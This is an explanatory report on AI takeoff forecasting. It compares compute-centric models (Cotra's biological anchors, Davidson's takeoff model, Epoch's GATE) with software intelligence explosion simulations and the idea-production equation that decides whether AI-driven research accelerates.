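# Does the Timing of an AI Singularity Depend on Computing Power and the Replacement of Human Labour?

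## What a singularity, a takeoff and human obsolescence mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves faster and faster, until its progress exceeds anything past trends would suggest. Most versions of the idea rest on a feedback loop. Building AI is intellectual work, so an AI that is good at intellectual work can help build a better AI, which can then do the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and people have begun trying to forecast where the loop leads. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the date of explosive progress may depend only on how much computing power exists and how much human work AI has taken over. In that case, forecasters could in principle estimate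 the year by measuring both quantities and extending the trends. But the date may also depend on things like how quickly research problems get harder, which are much more difficult to measure.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

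"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument only gets from one very capable machine to a second, better one. The second may not be able to improve on itself by as much or as quickly, since the easy improvements go first and the remaining ones are harder. Good has to assume that the skill of successive designers rises faster than the difficulty of design, and he never proves this. Good (1962) had earlier supposed that once engineers had built a machine with a baby's intelligence, they could reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more in cost. That is a guess about how fast the difficulty rises, and his whole forecast depends on it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some necessary input stays scarce.

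### Four kinds of explosion

The vocabulary of this debate overlaps badly, and four different claims tend to go by the same names.

An equation has a *mathematical singularity* when one of its quantities reaches infinity at a finite date. On a graph, the curve steepens towards a vertical line. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the word only in this sense, and doubts that anyone in the field expects the quantity to actually reach infinity. Some physical or practical limit will stop the process first. The equation might still be right about the period before that limit, which could be brief and yet cover many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of capability. Where "singularity" refers to the real world below, it means that period.

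Chan and colleagues define an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Progress that ran at ten times its present pace for two years and then slowed again would count. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the singularity as an end state and the intelligence explosion as the process leading to it. The usage below follows Chan and colleagues.

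*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Progress that speeds up only because companies keep buying more chips doesn't count, however fast it gets. Self-sustaining acceleration might still begin too gradually to count as an intelligence explosion. It also doesn't have to lead to a singularity, since Ord shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever approaching a vertical line.

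Cunningham and colleagues settled on this term because the more popular one, "recursive self-improvement", no longer has a definite meaning. A note by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists its competing uses. Some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and still others only to AI that improves itself with no human help. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even if a few generations of AI each get better at improving the next, the acceleration may not last.

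*Explosive economic growth* concerns the output of the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* distinguishes three cases: a permanent increase in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought (from near zero to over two percent a year); a growth rate that rises without bound; and output that becomes infinite in finite time. AI could take off without the economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at tasks with easily checked results, such as optimising algorithms, while the broad abilities that matter for most economic output lag behind.

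A *timeline* is the date at which AI reaches a given ability, while *takeoff* is how fast AI then moves from partial automation to far beyond human ability. In the passage on the intelligence explosion, which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge reprinted in *Technological Singularity*, Good also predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. That timeline was wrong, but the error doesn't make his argument about takeoff stronger or weaker.

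### Compute

Compute means computing power. *Training compute* builds a model, *experiment compute* tests research ideas, and *inference compute* runs finished models, including any that work as researchers. A company can move many of its chips between these uses, but a chip running an automated researcher can't test that researcher's ideas at the same time. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer already has enough inference compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming that expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's systems. The developer might not have enough experiment compute to test all their ideas.

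*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead uses the term for the research labour that a stock of chips can supply, measured in human researchers. This report uses the first meaning.

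### Human obsolescence

Human obsolescence here means that human work, or human judgment in decisions, no longer adds much to what AI achieves on its own. This could happen at quite different times in AI research, in the wider labour market and in decision-making.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes a test for research in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which asks how far output would fall if all the humans were removed. In every major sector of the economy, the answer has always been 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but they would stand idle without anyone to operate them. Cotra says machines reach *adequacy* when they can first produce anything by themselves, however badly. They reach *parity* when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would make the work go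 better. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can do nothing more useful than defer to the computer on every move.

Obsolescence belongs near the supremacy end of this scale, because at parity people may still be much better than AI at important parts of the job. Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The predicted date for adequacy is a timeline, and the roughly three years from adequacy to supremacy are a takeoff.

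The test also shows a problem with measuring AI by the "share" of human work it can do. People and machines complement each other, so the losses from removing each need not add up to 100%. An AI that handles nine research tasks in ten could still have to stop without people if the other tasks depend on the tenth.

In the wider labour market, the test must also cover physical work. Cotra singles out the production of AI itself, which includes chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and the rest of the supply chain. Running these without people would take robots and an extremely diverse set of skills. We cannot tell from employment figures alone when this point arrives. Cunningham and colleagues note that people may keep research jobs because of regulation or slow adoption, even if AI can match them at equal cost.

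People could also become obsolete as decision-makers. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that involving people in important decisions will come to look irresponsible once machines are the better alternative. He compared them to twelve-year-olds, whom employers would not want even at a dollar an hour. But formal authority might not follow useful judgment. A law might require a human signature on decisions to which the human adds nothing, or an institution might hand decisions over to machines while human judgment was still useful.

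### The idea-production equation

Good's missing premise has a precise form. Most models of AI-driven research borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the versions for AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is the level of AI software, usually its efficiency: how much a given amount of compute achieves. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
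- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they "step on each other's toes" by duplicating work, and at λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

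Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, δ L^λ A^(−β). If L stays fixed, as with a constant team of humans, and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises, so the team makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. A company has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady.

Now let AI do the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, so research labour becomes compute times efficiency, L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

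dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C held constant, everything turns on whether λ is greater than β. If it is, each gain in software adds more research than the rising difficulty takes away, and growth accelerates with no new chips and no people. This is the premise that Good left unproved.

The condition is usually stated as a ratio, r = λ/β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this ratio the returns to research effort, following earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the automated workforce, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth fades. Chan and colleagues cite three estimates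 of r, each for a different subfield of AI research, and two of them have error ranges that include values both above and below 1.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a date. If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.5, and each doubling of A takes 84% as long as the one before (2 to the power −0.25). If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about five and the third a little over four, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 38 months. If the values of λ and β are swapped, r is about 0.67 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so there is no singularity.

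In the equation, compute (C) multiplies the speed of the process but has no effect on r, so more chips bring a singularity closer but do not affect whether one occurs. In the example with r = 1.5, starting with twice the compute shortens the wait from 38 months to about 22.

Below, r means λ/β. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which equals 1 when λ/β does but otherwise gives different numbers (1.25 instead of 1.5 in the example).

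Setting L equal to C × A assumes that humans do none of the research, so the equation describes research after full automation and doesn't show how long it takes to get there. It counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, as if experiments needed none. It also treats labour as a headcount. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord similarly argues that, with A as efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, and that a model of exploding intelligence is still missing.

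### Three views of the date

Forecasters differ over which of these simplifications matter. Some think compute and automation together set the date, because more compute yields more capable AI, AI takes over more of the research, and progress speeds up well before the last human researcher becomes redundant. Others think better software alone could set off an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can do the research, if r is above 1. A third group thinks AI must first automate the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) argues that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones has since called such limits "weak links". He observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

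## The view that compute and automation together set the date

This view grew out of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who proposed the obsolescence test described above. The report estimates when a developer could afford enough compute to train a "transformative" AI (TAI), one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added automation to the calculation. In his version, AI takes over part of the work of building better AI well before it can do all of it, which makes the date earlier.

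The research group Epoch AI, which published a guide to Cotra's report in 2022, gives several reasons to focus on compute. Researchers had invented many successful AI designs decades earlier, but they only became competitive once there was enough compute to train them. Compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, while algorithms had become 44 times as efficient since 2012. AI models had also improved along regular curves, known as scaling laws, as developers trained them with more compute. Compute is easy to count, while data and algorithms have no standard unit. This makes compute convenient to forecast, but doesn't show that it matters most.

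### From brains to a date

Cotra first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using only the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had built such a model, so she starts from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and estimates in several ways how much computation went into "training" it. She then gives each estimate a weight. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

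| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
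| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight goes to the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Cotra puts most of the weight on the neural network anchors. They assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as the brain and has the number of parameters (adjustable values) typical of such a network. Scaling laws then suggest how many pieces of training data it needs. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It may take a second to learn whether the model guessed the next word correctly, but months to learn whether it ran a project well. With a longer horizon, each piece of data takes far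 more compute. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

The evolution anchor is cruder. It is based on the assumption that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford these amounts. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Together these trends increase effective compute tenfold about every two and a half years, so a requirement ten times larger delays the date by about that long, or longer once spending reaches its cap. Her calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050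 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

### The Full Takeoff Model

In Cotra's calculation, AI has no effect on AI progress until someone trains the transformative model. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, keeps her range of requirements but lets weaker AI systems contribute to progress before then. His Full Takeoff Model repeats the same calculation at each small time step.

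Davidson's model starts from the effective compute of the largest training run, which is algorithmic efficiency times operations per dollar times dollars spent. Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20% of them after a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them after one of 10^36, where both figures are the compute needed using 2020 algorithms. The model interpolates between these points.

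Each task counts in proportion to the wages people earned doing it in 2020. Davidson's full study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, defines cognitive tasks as anything that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes a plumber's decisions about how to fix a leak, but not the physical work of fixing it. AI "could readily automate" a task if businesses could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it, whether or not anyone has actually lost a job.

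Automation then increases effective compute through three loops, which Davidson sketches in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*:

- AI that can do more tasks has more economic impact and attracts more investment, which pays for larger training runs.
- It speeds up the design of chips, which makes compute cheaper.
- It speeds up research on algorithms, which makes each operation more productive.

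The next training run then has more effective compute, AI can do more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

How much automation raises output depends on the tasks that remain. If AI does half of all tasks, people can spend twice as much time on the other half, so output at least doubles. AI can also do its half on a far larger scale than people did, which raises output further until the human half becomes a bottleneck. Davidson estimates that automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3. The exponent 3 reflects his guess about how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Under these formulas, output rises by a factor of 1.25 to about 2 when AI does a fifth of the tasks, 2 to 8 when it does half, and 4 to 64 when it does three-quarters.

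The same reasoning applies to research, so most of the acceleration comes late, but it begins well before AI can do everything. Davidson also expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI that can do 20% of the economy's tasks might already do 40% of the tasks in AI research. He includes limits that remain after full automation, because some tasks are done by machines and can't be done by people or AI. In algorithm research, those machines are the computers that run experiments.

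Human investment also grows. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can do about 6% of tasks. Worldwide spending on compute then doubles about every three years, and the largest training run's share of that compute triples every year until it reaches a limit. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles compute per dollar about five times. The figure for algorithms is 1.25, which is an estimate of the ratio r introduced above.

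### How the model arrives at three years and 2043

With Davidson's best-guess values, human investment alone would take about 12 years to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate them all. The feedback from automation cuts this to about five.

Many of these values are guesses. To see how the results vary with them, Epoch AI programmed the model and ran it 10,000 times with different values, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median date of full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the date Davidson gets from Cotra's method with the same training requirements. A tenth of the runs reached full automation before 2030, and at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100.

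In a simplified example, effective compute starts at GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows by one order of magnitude a year. It reaches 10^32 in 2029, when AI could automate 20% of tasks. Full automation requires another four orders of magnitude, which take four more years at the same pace, so it comes in 2033. But if AI's own contribution doubles the pace halfway through this takeoff, the first two orders take two years and the last two take one. Takeoff then lasts three years and ends in 2032.

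If full automation requires ten times more compute, 10^37 instead of 10^36, and the gap stays at four orders of magnitude, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10^33 instead of 10^32. Takeoff then starts in 2030 and ends in 2033, a year later but just as fast. If the requirement were a thousand times larger, takeoff would come three years later.

For a given requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up progress. If the requirement stays at 10^36 but AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30, it reaches that first level in 2027. If the pace again doubles halfway across, takeoff lasts four and a half years and ends in mid-2031, half a year earlier than with the narrow gap. Davidson also finds this link between slower takeoff and earlier full automation in the full model.

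Effective compute grows more slowly in Davidson's model than in this example, so the requirement matters more. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, roughly two years for each order of magnitude. The median takeoff also shortened, from 2.9 years to 1.7. If full automation is easier to reach, the gap before it is probably smaller. Developers will also use a smaller share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can expand their training runs quickly by taking a larger share.

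In the model, the training requirement affects the length of takeoff more than any other parameter, followed by the size of the gap. Nobody can observe either one directly. The next most important parameters are how much research suffers when many researchers work in parallel, the returns to algorithm research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work.

Davidson's evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post he wrote while the report was still a draft, he notes that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. A comparable increase in an AI model's size would take about ten times the training compute, which suggests a gap of one order of magnitude. Automating a fifth of a job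 is also hard without reorganising the rest, so partial automation may not come much before full automation.

However, machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without coming close to doing all of them. AI could likewise take over many tasks that suit it and remain far from doing the others. I think this argument fits present-day AI better, because the comparison with chimpanzees treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI's abilities are very uneven.

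### GATE

Davidson's model assumes that spending on AI grows faster after the wake-up, but doesn't explain why anyone invests. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's successor model, an imaginary planner chooses how to divide the world's output among consumption, chips and data centres, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital. The planner tries to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. If automation is expected to bring a large return, the planner gives up consumption now to build more compute. Fast construction costs extra, so a sudden increase in the budget doesn't immediately produce a proportional increase in chips.

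In GATE, training compute affects which tasks AI can do, and inference compute affects how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Users can assume that displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good. They can also add a fixed resource, such as land, that still limits growth after AI has automated all labour.

GATE predicts paths that depend on these settings rather than a single date. In general, automation raises output, the extra output pays for more compute, and growth can accelerate until scarce inputs or unautomated tasks slow it down. The planner is idealised because it normally foresees exactly how much automation each amount of compute will bring. Epoch expects uncertainty to reduce investment and offers a setting that adds uncertainty to the model. The planner also has no competitors, whereas real AI companies may invest partly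 to keep up with each other.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought it was better than earlier models at showing how money from automation pays for new chip factories, but that its assumptions about research were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance" in speed or quality. When he ran the model, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. His judgment is provisional, since he spent only about three hours on the review and wasn't sure what the model included. His criticism of the research assumptions resembles Ord's complaint that the idea-production equation leaves out growing intelligence.

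### What the record shows so far

These models date from 2020 to 2025, and some of their assumptions can now be checked against real data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an article from February 2026, draws on John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and the falling price of compute, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They ignored the length of training runs, which turned out to matter somewhat.

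Their large error was in algorithms, whose efficiency they expected to improve by about 30% a year. It improved by about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a model that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image test. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecast.

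When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's best-guess scenario, the date of full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the training requirement by a factor of 5,000, because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. So only about half of the total shift comes from measured growth, and the rest depends on that judgment. The error about algorithms also weakens the case for tracking raw compute alone. "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) likewise reports that algorithms have recently contributed most of the growth in capabilities. The framework can account for this finding because effective compute includes algorithms, but algorithmic progress is harder to measure and extrapolate than growth in chips.

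According to the article, AI's help with AI research had barely begun to have effects as of February 2026. The feedback loops had therefore hardly been tested.

### Kannegieter's case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's report in 2023, accepted the feedback loops but gave five reasons to expect them to run more slowly.

Davidson's model and GATE both leave out training data. Kannegieter expected AI-written text to pollute the internet and lawsuits to restrict which data developers could use. Either might still happen, but the measured efficiency gains up to 2025 show no sign that a shortage of good data had slowed progress below Davidson's forecast.

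He also doubted that more compute would give 2020-era models common sense. He pointed to ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program had scored 31% and people 84%. AI can now solve most puzzles of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

Kannegieter's related worry, that rare situations would keep AI out of safety-critical jobs, has held up better. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. The cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week by then, according to "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026).

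His economic argument was that automation would raise GDP by less than Davidson assumes, which would weaken the investment loop by leaving less money for AI. Companies may replace people with AI that is cheaper but somewhat worse, and displaced workers may not find equally productive jobs. However, AI companies can raise money by taking a larger share of the existing economy, and AI spending up to 2025 grew about as fast as the models predicted.

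The objection that most affects the model concerns λ, the parameter in the idea-production equation that sets how much parallel research speeds up progress. Davidson sets it at 0.7, so that twice as many researchers make progress about 62% faster. Kannegieter argued that the research Davidson cites supports a value nearer 0.1, at which doubling the researchers adds only 7%. With Davidson's other best guesses unchanged, the lower value delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. One reader replied that an AI assistant that makes every researcher twice as fast adds no extra people to duplicate each other's work, so the penalty for parallel research shouldn't apply. This reply is convincing for assistants, but less so for millions of AI researchers working in parallel.

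Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would set progress back by about 20 months. Such a shock could push back the date in any forecast that depends on chips, and none of the models includes it.

### Does ability follow effective compute, and how much is enough?

The approach assumes that a more efficient algorithm is equivalent to more chips. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new kind of AI might make such calculations irrelevant. By analogy, spending more on the methods of 1900 could not have produced a working aeroplane. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such change had occurred by early 2026 and that progress had mostly followed the expected curves. The main exception was a jump around 2024, when developers began to let models reason for longer before answering.

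This is decent evidence that effective compute is a useful measure over a few years, but weaker evidence about full automation, because under the framework, almost any invention can be counted afterwards as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Davidson himself gave about a 6% chance to a sudden jump around the human level worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.

The training requirement is even more uncertain. Cotra's anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, or 13 orders of magnitude. The article argues that the extremes roughly cancel out. The anchor it treats as most plausible, a brain-sized model that can plan over hours or days, lies near the middle, and using it alone barely changes the date. Faster growth in effective compute also reduces how much an error shifts the date. If effective compute rises tenfold a year, an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by three years,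 compared with about six at the pace Davidson assumed.

In a comment reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph raised a problem that this defence doesn't address. To estimate from the brain how much compute the algorithms of 2020 would need, Cotra assumed that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of AI in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet even at Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 250 over twenty years. At the rate Epoch measured, it would fall by a factor of more than a billion.

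## The view that better software alone could set off an explosion

Cotra and Davidson both make the date depend on how much compute developers can afford. On the software view, AI progress might explode even if the supply of chips stopped growing as soon as AI could do all AI research. AI would still reach that point sooner with more compute, but the pace afterwards would depend mainly on software. Davidson helped develop this view after moving to Forethought, a nonprofit research organisation.

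### How the loop would work

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define software as everything that improves AI except more compute, including model design, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools. They then suppose that AI can replace everyone who does research on this software.

One result would be a huge number of automated researchers. Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, because OpenAI's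 inference compute can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. By contrast, Davidson guesses in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the top people behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits".

These counts could be too high at first, because the first AI to match human experts may need to think for much longer than they do. If it takes thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this disadvantage to shrink soon, because better software also reduces the computing power needed to run models.

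The automated researchers then improve the software in two ways. They can make a model run on less compute, so the same chips can run more copies, which Tadepalli compares to population growth. They can also make each copy more capable. A company can often convert efficiency into capability. If a new training method needs less compute, the company can use it to train a larger model on the same chips. In either case, the research workforce grows without any new hardware.

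Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Eth and Davidson illustrate it with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month and needs two papers to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, r is about 0.63 and progress keeps slowing even though the workforce grows. If each takes only 50% more, r is about 1.7 and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

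Software could improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If automation shortens the first doubling to a month and r is 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think leading AI systems were improving at roughly that yearly rate in 2025 from software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r were 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

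Software improvements also take effect sooner than hardware improvements. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while a better chip requires factories and data centres that take years to build. Anyone who tracked only the world's stock of chips would therefore get little warning of a software explosion.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

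The toy example shows that an explosion is possible but not how large it would be. Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to estimate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins on the day a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company never adds compute and never pauses for safety checks, legal review or to let people catch up. The equation is a version of the idea-production equation with experiments included:

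dS/dt = a (L^α C^(1−α))^λ S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is AI research labour, which grows in proportion to S, and C is experiment compute, which stays fixed. The constant a sets the overall speed. The new exponent α (alpha) sets how much labour matters compared with experiments. In this formula, plentiful labour can make up for scarce experiments fairly easily, an assumption that critics of the software view dispute. Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β, and r becomes λα/β.

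Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden make r fall steadily as it approaches a limit, where r reaches zero. They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
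| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To compare the results with ordinary AI progress, they assume that about half of recent progress came from software and half from compute, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. The growth rates that Crox took from Epoch for 2020 to 2025 imply a similar split. If software's share has since risen above half, as Anthropic's account of recent progress suggests, the same software gains equal more years of overall progress.

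Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%, respectively. Three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and also between ChatGPT's first model and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced at the end of 2024.

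Much of the 60% comes from the immediate speed-up rather than the feedback loop. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed at that pace, one year would bring six years of software progress, which meets the three-year mark. Under the assumed range, the chance of a speed-up of at least six is about 60%. The runs that accelerate afterwards and the runs that fade seem roughly to cancel out. The loop matters more for the four-month result. Three years of progress in four months would take a steady speed-up of 18. The chance of a speed-up that large is only about one in five, yet about 40% of the runs reach the four-month result.

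One of the estimates behind the immediate speed-up comes from a survey of five AI researchers. Their answers about overall progress averaged a factor of 5, equivalent to 10 for software alone, but when they considered each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. The equation gives 15. Having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share the same experiment compute. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a further factor of 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

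How far software can improve is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, against an estimated 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, so efficiency could rise by about four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of experience in 30 years, far less data per connection than developers would give an AI model per parameter. People also spend little of their lives learning their profession. Multiplying these factors gives a very large number, but each one is a guess, and no measured gain comes close to that total. The 700-fold saving on training a model like GPT-2 is just under three orders of magnitude.

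In a second version, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%, but Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the more favourable values they used for r and the software limit at the earlier starting point. They conclude that progress could easily average three times its recent pace for a year and might exceed ten times that pace, but would not reach 30 times without a radically new approach to AI.

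Davidson and Houlden's position lies between two others. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while the median forecast in *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's runs. Their simulation can't settle this disagreement, because it treats software as a single number and doesn't represent the discoveries that would raise it. It also gives no calendar date, because it starts only when AI research is fully automated.

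### The need to retrain

A better training algorithm doesn't by itself improve a model that already exists. If each new generation needs a three-month training run, even millions of automated researchers must wait that long to benefit from a better algorithm they discover.

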